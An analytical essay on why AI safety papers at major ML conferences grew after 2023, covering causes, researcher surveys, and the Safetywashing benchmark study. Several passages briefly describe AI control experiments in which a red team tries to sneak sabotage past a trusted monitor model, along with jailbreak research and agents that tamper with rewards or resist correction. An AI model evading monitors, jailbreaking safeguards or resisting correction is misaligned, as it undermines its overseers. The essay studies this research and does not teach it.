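Conference counts miss workshop papers, company reports, forum posts, and preprints never submitted to a conference. One earlier collection of alignment research contained 707 full-length preprints and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum. Posts are usually shorter and don't go through the same review, so one post isn't equivalent to one preprint. Still, a conference count would miss nearly all of the posts.

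The counts also leave out some reviewed research at the conferences themselves. NeurIPS has a separate track for evaluations and datasets, and another for position papers. Silva and Oduro excluded dataset and benchmark tracks. The three-conference count probably did too, because the two studies have the same number of papers from the main conferences for 2020, 2022 and 2023. Safety researchers produce a lot of benchmarks, so the omission could be substantial.

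Some topics are much better represented outside the main tracks. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by the consultancy Arb Research, lists 22 papers on control in its section *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, while the main conferences accepted 9 from 2019 to 2026. Arb Research acknowledges that the review mostly captures problems that researchers can already write papers about, so earlier-stage work is probably missing from both the review and the conferences.

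## Did the campaigns cause the growth?

The number of safety papers at the main conferences rose sharply in 2024, within about two years of CAIS's first programs and little more than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. At least five things could have caused the growth, and each would probably have left different evidence.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The campaigns | Growth that starts among people connected to them, on topics from their agendas |
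| Usable language models | Growth about a year after ChatGPT, on topics that involve language models, mostly among people with no connection to the campaigns |
| AI companies | Many papers with company authors, and students choosing topics that lead to jobs |
| Public warnings | More researchers worried about extinction, and more research on AI systems escaping control |
| Government demand | More research on testing and regulating AI, after new public money |

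These causes overlap. CAIS, for example, published the best-known public warning, helped start the NSF safety program, and advised on the science part of Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. Some papers may also have depended on two causes at once. A professor might have written a safety paper only because she had both a grant and a language model to experiment on, so the shares of growth credited to each cause need not add up to 100 percent.

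### Papers from outside the safety organizations

In the three-conference count, safety papers with no known connection to a safety organization or funder rose from 4 out of 9 in 2019 to 804 out of 954 in 2026. These unconnected papers therefore made up

(804 − 4) / (954 − 9) = 800 / 945 ≈ 85 percent

of the increase. The other 15 percent is a rough measure of the research that safety organizations and funders directly wrote or supported.

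That 15 percent somewhat overstates the campaigns' direct share, because the researchers' list of organizations includes AI companies. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic could account for as many as 232 of the roughly 600 connected papers. If companies produced the same proportion of the connected papers in 2026, and the campaigns contributed to none of those, the direct share would be only about 9 percent. Correcting for affiliations that the search missed would raise the share slightly.

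The choice of final year also matters, because connected researchers did a larger share of the work during the 2024 jump than in 2026. About 450 connected papers date from before 2026. Even if these include every safety paper from 2019 to 2023, at least a fifth of the papers from 2024 and 2025 had a connection, and the share could be as high as two fifths. This pattern would appear if a campaign succeeded and outsiders took up its subject, but also if a small group happened to be working on a subject when it became popular.

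This arithmetic shows how large the campaigns' hidden effects would have to be, though not what caused any particular paper. Even if the campaigns caused every additional connected paper, they would have caused half of the growth only if they also caused about 330 of the 800 additional unconnected papers, or two in five.

### Language models and the timing of the jump

ChatGPT came out after the ICLR 2023 submission deadline and about two months before the ICML 2023 deadline. The NeurIPS 2023 deadline, in May, left time for only a quick project. The 2024 conferences were the first for which researchers had most of a year after the release to prepare papers, and safety's share of papers nearly tripled.

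Safety's share grew slowly before ChatGPT, from 0.7 percent in 2020 to 1.0 percent in 2022, although Open Philanthropy had been supporting doctoral students since 2018. However, most of the campaigns' programs began in 2022 or later. A project can easily take a year or two to get from a grant to a conference, so many of the resulting papers would have appeared from 2024 onward. ChatGPT alone could have produced much the same growth.

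The topics are better evidence for language models as the cause of the growth. Alignment training and red teaming are two of the four largest topics, and both depend heavily on having language models to study. Interpretability, which overtook adversarial robustness as the largest topic in 2023, was not in CAIS's original agenda, though Open Philanthropy funded it. Language models also made some research very cheap, since anyone could look for ways around ChatGPT's safeguards for free.

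A comparison with AI ethics research slightly supports the idea that the campaigns caused the growth. Ethics researchers got the same language models at the same time, but their share of papers at Silva and Oduro's ten venues changed little while safety's grew rapidly. A new technology evidently doesn't enlarge every field that studies its harms. Still, language models may just have made more new experiments possible in safety than in ethics, and the count's definition of safety favored research on the most advanced models.

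### Warnings, companies and governments

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). CAIS credited the Statement with making extinction risk acceptable to discuss publicly, and cited a direct response from Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister.

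In a poll that July, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same sentence. About 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024. Without earlier polls of the same groups, these results can't show whether the Statement changed anyone's mind.

Fear of extinction does not seem to explain most of the new research. It would probably have led to a lot of work on AI systems that deceive people or resist control, but the main conferences published only 43 papers on scheming, deception and control from 2019 to 2026. The Statement may instead have made safety a more respectable subject for researchers who were already interested. That could have led to more papers on any safety topic, including ones with no obvious relation to extinction.

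The three large AI companies have authors on at most a tenth of the safety papers. They probably mattered more as employers and as makers of the models that other people studied. A student who hoped to join a company's safety team had a good reason to publish on alignment training, even if nobody from a nonprofit had encouraged them to. Readers would not be able to see that motive in the paper.

Most government funding came too late to explain the 2024 jump. NSF announced its program in 2023, and Britain launched the much larger Alignment Project in July 2025. Tests for dangerous capabilities, which governments need, are also still a small topic at the main conferences, though the count probably misses many papers on them.

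### Researchers' opinions changed before their publications did

If the campaigns or the warnings worked by persuading people, researchers' opinions should have changed before or during the jump. AI Impacts, an organization that studies the future of AI, has repeatedly asked researchers who published at leading AI conferences whether society should prioritize safety research more. Its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the share who said yes rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 69 percent in 2022. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 paper based on a 2019 survey, found that a strong majority already favored prioritizing safety research. Much of the change therefore probably happened before CAIS existed.

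*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a survey from the fall of 2023, after ChatGPT and the Statement. Seventy percent of respondents wanted safety to have more priority, almost exactly the same share as a year earlier. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad stayed at 5 percent. On a broader question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, the share giving at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 to 38 percent.

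Persuasion does not easily explain the growth, because researchers' stated opinions hardly changed before the number of safety papers more than tripled in a year. It seems more likely that acting on an opinion many of them already held became easier and more rewarding.

Another part of the survey suggests why so few had acted on it earlier. Grace and colleagues summarized Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI may give people what they ask for rather than what they want. A majority of respondents (54 percent) considered this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it was harder than other problems. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today.

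The unchanged 70 percent may not mean that opinion stayed the same. The question was whether safety should have more priority than it has now, so if respondents thought its priority had risen since 2022, the same answer would mean they wanted it to have more priority than they had wanted then. Also, only about 15 percent of the people contacted took part.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues criticized the AI Impacts surveys for asking researchers to put probabilities on extinction. In the summer of 2024, they had asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Of 3,718 answers, 3 percent were about existential risk and 4 percent about alignment and control, compared with 11 percent about malicious use and 9 percent about misinformation.

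The two surveys are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation. The newer survey also doesn't show that safety researchers are unconcerned about extinction. Safety made up only 4 to 6 percent of main-conference papers in 2024 and 2025, so the 7 percent who named existential risk or alignment could in principle have written most of the safety papers.

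*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78 percent of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and self-preservation. This idea is a basic part of the argument that AI could seek power. Many experts had evidently come to take catastrophic risks seriously without learning the usual arguments, which suggests that the campaigns' teaching had not reached these experts.

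Opinions may have changed much more since then. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey, 35 percent said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 percent said faster progress would. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. AI Impacts also ran its survey in 2024, the year of the jump, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* described the results as still to come.

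### Effects that acknowledgments miss

The campaigns could have caused many papers that never mention them. A professor who switches to safety because of a grant may keep working on it with other money, and the professor's students may do the same after they leave. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call had 23 known recipients at universities and similar institutions. If each grant led indirectly to four unconnected papers in 2026, that would be 92 papers, or more than a tenth of the increase in unconnected papers. Four is a guess, but someone could check it by tracking the recipients' former students.

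The campaigns could also have trained people who later reviewed safety papers, but this effect was probably small in 2024. If reviewers accepted safety papers at the usual rate of about a quarter, authors submitted roughly 1,400 of them that year. At three reviews per paper and five papers per reviewer, the conferences needed more than 800 people to review them. They had published only 206 safety papers in the previous four years, so most of the reviewers must have come from neighboring subjects such as robustness and language processing.

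Early papers and benchmarks might have had a larger effect. The Center for AI Safety says that its 2023 paper on bypassing the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models "created the field" of automatic attacks on language models. The paper was clearly influential, but so many people were already attacking ChatGPT by hand that another group might have automated the search for attacks within months. In that case, the paper only made the field start sooner.

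Counting how often safety papers by unconnected authors cite earlier papers that the campaigns funded could help test such claims. However, authors also cite work out of courtesy or because reviewers expect it. It would be more informative to measure how often unconnected groups use a funded benchmark or method in their own experiments, and whether they had a good alternative.

### What participants say

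The career advice organization 80,000 Hours argues directly in *AI safety fieldbuilding* that the campaigns worked. It estimates that the number of people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI rose from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025. It attributes some of this growth to language models but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without field-building. Its main evidence is the Coefficient Giving survey, in which more than 60 percent of respondents named a specific field-building project as one of the most important influences on their careers.

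Those respondents were already in or close to the field, so their answers can't show how many would have joined it anyway. 80,000 Hours also cites the nearly 1,000 people who took a BlueDot Impact course and now work full time on safety. It calculates that if the courses made each person around 10 percent more likely to join, the courses are responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, but that result depends on the 10 percent figure, which is an assumption.

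The evidence on training programs for new safety researchers is similar. *Where do MATS alumni go?* uses a 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni, and includes the caveats that successful alumni were more likely to respond and that respondents' views of the program's effect are subjective. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships and finds that around 80 percent still work in AI safety. Its author was looking for collaborators to estimate how many would have done so without a fellowship.

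### A study that could separate the explanations

An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety training programs in 2026 found that none had published a comparison between participants and rejected applicants.

If a program scores its applicants and accepts those above a cutoff, researchers can use a method called regression discontinuity. It compares people just above the cutoff with people just below it, who should be very similar. In its simplest form, researchers fit the equation

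*Y* = *a* + *τD* + *b*(*S* − *c*) + *e*,

where *Y* is the number of safety papers a person publishes at the main conferences in the next three years, *S* is the person's score and *c* is the cutoff. *D* is 1 for people the program accepted and 0 for everyone else, and *e* covers all other influences. The term with *b* allows for the tendency of higher-scoring applicants to publish more anyway. The program's effect is *τ*, the sudden jump in publications at the cutoff. ChatGPT reached both groups at the same time, so it should not produce a jump.

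Open Philanthropy and CAIS presumably know who applied for the 2021 grants and the computing cluster, so the analysis would not need a survey. Whoever classifies the papers should not know which authors the program accepted. The analysis should also include each person's earlier safety papers, because otherwise a program could look effective just by accepting mostly people who already work on safety.

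The main difficulty, as with the doctoral fellowships, is sample size. If 30 percent of accepted applicants later publish a safety paper, compared with 20 percent of similar rejected ones, even a simple comparison needs about 290 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Regression discontinuity needs more, so most of these programs would have to combine their data.

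Some people who run training programs object that a few exceptional participants produce most of the benefit, and that a comparison near the cutoff leaves them out. They are right, but exceptional applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the comparison could make a program look either worse or better than it is. A program could get clearer results by accepting its best applicants as usual and choosing among the borderline ones by lottery. The objection to a lottery is that every place matters if very powerful AI is only a few years away, but selectors can hardly tell which borderline applicants are better, so little would be lost.

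A different comparison could test the effect of workshops. One could match authors at CAIS's 2022 workshop who had never published on safety before with authors who had similar records at other NeurIPS workshops that year. If both groups published similar amounts of safety research from 2024 onward, ChatGPT probably drew them in. If the CAIS group published much more, the workshop may have helped, although its authors had already shown some interest in safety by submitting to it.

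Comparisons between people miss benefits that spread to everyone. If a rejected professor uses a benchmark that a funded laboratory built, the grant will look less useful than it was. Researchers could detect such effects by comparing whole topics. For example, they could check whether research on Trojans in language models, which had a competition and prizes, grew faster than research on other attacks that were equally practical to study but had no such support. Few topics are suitable, so this could detect a large effect but probably not a small one.

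## What changed in the research when it was written for academic reviewers?

Safety researchers who wanted main-conference papers had to satisfy anonymous reviewers, most of whom came from neighboring subjects. This improved some of the research and made some topics much easier to publish than others.

Writing for academic reviewers probably helped most where safety researchers had been talking mostly to one another. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that language-processing researchers were frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts produce its behavior. The newcomers paid little attention to mainstream conferences and tended to reinvent existing methods. A reviewer who knows the older papers can point out such duplication before publication.

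Another group of researchers compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with flawed studies of ape language from about 50 years ago. They warned that a small, close-knit group had written most of the scheming papers and might be reading too much into models' behavior. They took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted better evidence for it, which skeptical reviewers are well placed to demand.

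The main drawback of writing for academic reviewers was the time it took. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Someone who expects AGI within two years may not want to write papers at all. In 2023 the AI professor David Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding machine learning venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write papers for those venues, and that they were too busy. His list did not include hostile reviewers, so a topic can be missing from conferences because researchers don't submit papers on it, rather than because reviewers reject them.

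### Why jailbreaks spread and control did not

A paper is easiest to review if it reports a better score on a familiar test, using models that other people can download. It also has to be finished before the next deadline. Research on jailbreaks meets these conditions. The HarmBench test, for example, contains 410 kinds of behavior that break laws or social norms. If the best existing attack gets a model to produce 40 percent of them and a student's new attack gets 60 percent, reviewers can see the improvement without having any opinion about superintelligence, and another student can start work on a defense. The main conferences had accepted 286 papers on red teaming by 2026.

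Reviewers had accepted only nine papers on control. In a typical control experiment, a capable model writes programs, a weaker but more trusted model checks them for sabotage, and a team of people looks for ways to get sabotage past the checks. Researchers can score the result, so control can be measured. But they can't count on a model to attempt sabotage on its own, so they usually instruct it to. A reviewer may reasonably doubt that the result would carry over to a model with its own reasons for sabotage. Designing the tasks, checks and attacks also takes much longer than running an existing test.

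Reviewers may not be the main reason for the difference. Arb Research's review lists more papers on control than the conferences have accepted, but many come from people at nonprofits and companies who may never submit to a conference. A reader who disagreed with the article at Transformer wrote that most participants in the MATS training program publish at a main conference, and that the others work on things academics don't find interesting. The reader was defending the program, but the comment also suggests how selection works, because a student who wants an academic job will learn which topics academics don't find interesting.

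Access to models also limits which topics researchers can choose. Krueger said many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced systems. But those who do may find it harder to publish. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start.

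### How Ren and colleagues measured capability

If reviewers reward better scores on safety benchmarks, it matters what those benchmarks measure. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models score higher on them simply because they are more capable. Most of the researchers worked at CAIS, and Hendrycks contributed the idea. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting work as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves everything else.

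They started with 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test so that the average model scored 0 and the standard deviation was 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighting of the tests that spreads the models out the most. The capability score of model *i* is

*C*ᵢ = Σⱼ *B*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ,

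where *B*ᵢⱼ is the model's rescaled score on test *j* and *v*ⱼ is the weight of that test. The squares of the weights add up to 1. If all 12 weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score about 3.5. Llama-3 70B, one of the better models in the study, scored 4.58, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56. This single number accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in the chat models' results.

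Ren and colleagues then ran the same models on safety benchmarks, arranged so that a higher score always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation with capability. This compares the order of the models on the two measures. For *n* models without ties it is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d*ᵢ is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models came in the same order on both measures except that two neighbors swapped places, the correlation would be 0.9, or 90 percent.

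For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent, though the study's wording leaves unclear whether this was with capability or with each other. Ren and colleagues considered anything below 40 percent low. They also estimated the computing used to train 21 of the models, which usually gave similar results.

### Which safety scores rose with capability

| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
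|---|---|---|
| Brier score | The model's probabilities are closer to the truth | 95.5% |
| QuALITY | It understands long passages better | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Its answers are closer to what people prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | Its confidence matches how often it is right | 20.1% |
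| GCG | It resists automated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It does less harm in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It is less inclined to repeat the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | It knows less that could help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly track general capability. The clearest case is QuALITY, which is a reading test, although researchers have used it in experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

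The two measures of calibration show how a reasonable choice of score can mislead. For a model's confidence in its chosen answers, the Brier score has two parts:

Brier = E[(*a*(*c*) − *c*)²] + E[*a*(*c*)(1 − *a*(*c*))],

where *c* is the model's stated confidence and *a*(*c*) is how often it is right at that confidence. Lower is better in this formula. The first part measures calibration, while the second mostly rewards accuracy. Suppose one model is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time, and another is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for each, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. Someone who compared them by Brier score would think the more accurate model was better calibrated.

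Only some of the results support Hendrycks and Woodside's advice from 2022. They regarded work on truthfulness as largely capabilities research, and TruthfulQA does closely track capability. They also recommended teaching models moral values instead of human preferences, but ETHICS, which Hendrycks led, tracked capability slightly more closely than MT-Bench, a test of preferences. MACHIAVELLI, which tests how a model behaves rather than what it knows about morality, did not. Ren and colleagues thought the difference between knowledge and behavior might explain the different results, but warned against relying on such distinctions without measuring.

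### What this means for work rewarded as safety

A research group can raise its score on about half of these benchmarks by training a bigger model. If reviewers treat the higher score as progress on safety, they are rewarding capabilities research. According to Ren and colleagues, this happens because people assume that anything by a well-known safety researcher is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and applicants want safety grants.

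A benchmark that tracks capability across models can still be useful within one model. If a researcher changes how a model is trained and its Brier score improves while its accuracy stays the same, its calibration has improved. Ren and colleagues replied that researchers tend to stop holding the model constant over time. Early research on image classifiers that could handle corrupted pictures used measures that adjusted for general accuracy, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. This is a good reason to build the control into the benchmark and, as Ren and colleagues recommend, to report every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

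They also suggested that researchers skip problems that scale will probably solve and work on the rest. This is a sensible rough guide, but a correlation between rankings doesn't show that the best model is good enough. If a property improves steadily with size but still fails once in a hundred cases, researchers may need to work on it.

The correlations are fairly imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40 percent is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0 to 70 percent, so the boundary between low and high correlations is unclear. Figures above 80 percent are much more reliable. Many of the models also belong to the same few families, which makes the sample less informative than 26 unrelated models would be.

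A strongly negative correlation is harder to interpret than a low one. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge on which wrong answers count as safer, so its scores correlate with capability about as strongly as QuALITY's do, but negatively. Nobody can use it to pass off a smarter model as safer, but a developer could get an excellent score by releasing a weak model. CAIS also helped develop WMDP, MACHIAVELLI and HarmBench, which all got good results, though its researchers reported the bad result for ETHICS.

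The study left out interpretability, anomaly detection and Trojans because they had no well-established benchmarks. Interpretability is the largest safety topic at the main conferences, so the results can't show what share of safety papers is really about capabilities. The study also tested benchmarks rather than the papers that used them. The Center for AI Safety therefore claimed more than its evidence showed when it told newsletter readers that much existing safety work did not measure or improve anything distinct from capabilities.

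In 2025, Roytburg and Miller applied the criticism to the use of benchmarks and red teaming as substitutes for judgments about values. The study by Ren and colleagues supports them on some benchmarks but much less on red teaming, since resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with capability. The models it tested are now at least two years old, and developers have since changed how they train models. Ren and colleagues wanted the correlations rechecked regularly as training methods changed.

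### Has safety become ordinary reliability research?

People who worry mainly about existential risk complain instead that safety became respectable by turning into work engineers would have done anyway. Hendrycks and Woodside warned of this kind of drift in 2022. A method that helps a classifier recognize blurry photographs is easy to publish and useful to companies, but it may do nothing about a system that deliberately hides what it is doing.

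One reply is that preventing ordinary failures is also safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition that counts research as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Under this definition, research on blurry photographs counts if it is meant to prevent car crashes, but not if it is meant only to win a competition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organizations often talk about their field.

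The recent growth doesn't depend on reliability research, because the counts that show safety reaching 8.3 percent of papers at the main conferences in 2026 put most reliability work in a separate category. The complaint is fairer about the choice of topics within safety. Jailbreaks and interpretability are not ordinary reliability research, but the conferences still publish very little on deception and control.

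### The literature outside existential risk

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh make nearly the opposite complaint. They think the attention to existential risk has hidden decades of useful engineering and made safety look like the project of one movement. They also worry that this attention leads people who doubt the arguments about existential risk to resist safety measures in general.

They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, Web of Science and Scopus, on 1 November 2023 to find out what safety researchers study. They looked for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. This gave 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following references from 11 influential ones. They dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use. After reading the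 rest, they kept 383.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as mislabeled training data or corrupted images. The next largest was about a lack of monitoring, which included research on explaining what models do. The smallest was "undesirable behavior", which included papers on agents that tamper with their own rewards, papers on agents that resist correction, and the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. When they sorted the papers by method, the largest group developed algorithms and tested them in experiments, and about 10 percent of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs. They concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of the safety engineering used in fields like aviation.

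Their review is good evidence that a large literature on practical safety exists, but weaker evidence about how the field divides its effort. "Robust" is a common word in statistics and machine learning, so searching for it was bound to return many papers on noise. The databases also leave out forum posts and most preprints, where people worried about existential risk had published much of their work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps and say that existential risk still deserves attention. To learn whether talk of extinction drives researchers away or makes the public resist safety measures, they would need to ask those people, because a review of papers cannot show it.

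The review suggests that before the jump of 2024, academic reviewers accepted many papers with a clear task and an experiment, but few about machines that resist correction.

### A few funders with shared beliefs

Some critics outside the field think safety became an academic subject largely because a few donors wanted it to. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes safety researchers as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It traces those values to effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a major moral priority.

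Ahmed and colleagues examined four of the community's activities: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these reinforce one another, and give the example of an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and studies safety research on forums in the evenings. Their account fits several programs of the Center for AI Safety, which advertised its first course to effective altruists and paid workshop authors to write about existential risk.

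The study describes one community and has no comparison group. Other academic fields also have shared beliefs, favorite funders and friends who recommend one another, so the study cannot show that safety research is unusual. Shazeda Ahmed said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that she and her colleagues began by looking at the FTX Future Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fortune backed the fund, was a prominent effective altruist, so starting there would make the field look more closely tied to that movement than it was.

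Ahmed also objected that research on the forums had no peer review, and that philanthropists had used NSF's $20 million program to move their ideas into traditional institutions. Those complaints are at odds, because traditional institutions provide the review that the forums lack. NSF's scientific reviewers, not the donors, chose which projects to fund.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres are much harsher. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping beliefs, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and criticized them in a 2024 paper. According to DAIR's summary, they argue that the drive to build AGI is rooted in the twentieth-century eugenics movement, and that supporters of AGI use the language of "safety" while building systems that harm marginalized groups and concentrate power.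 Their argument is based on the history of people and ideas, not on a study of a sample of research.

Gebru and Torres are right that the money came from few people. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute names eight current or former billionaires whom Gebru and Torres connect with these beliefs. Four of them helped pay for programs that brought safety into universities: Elon Musk, Vitalik Buterin, Bankman-Fried, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy.

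It is less clear that the shared label explains the effects of the funding. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* calls the beliefs loosely connected and asks whether the term is informative. The same list includes the investor Marc Andreessen, who has publicly attacked the idea of slowing AI down for safety. If one ideology leads some people to fund safety research and others to oppose it, we learn little about a particular grant from knowing the donor's ideology. A donor's philosophy can affect which experiments people do, but it doesn't make an experiment wrong.

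Both papers appeared in the same issue of *First Monday*, a journal about the internet. In *Introduction for the special issue*, the issue's editors, Burrell and Metcalf (2024), argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. If so, reviewers may filter out criticism of the industry as well as unusual safety topics. The limits are not absolute, though, since FAccT regularly publishes research on accountability and ICML has invited position papers from both ethics and safety researchers.

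Interpretability is perhaps the critics' best case. Hendrycks called the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, reported that the foundation had put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. Yet only about 5 percent of safety papers at the main conferences credit the foundation under its old name, and papers on deception and control are still rare there, even though it asked for research on both. Funders seem to have had the most influence when they backed topics that reviewers already knew how to judge.
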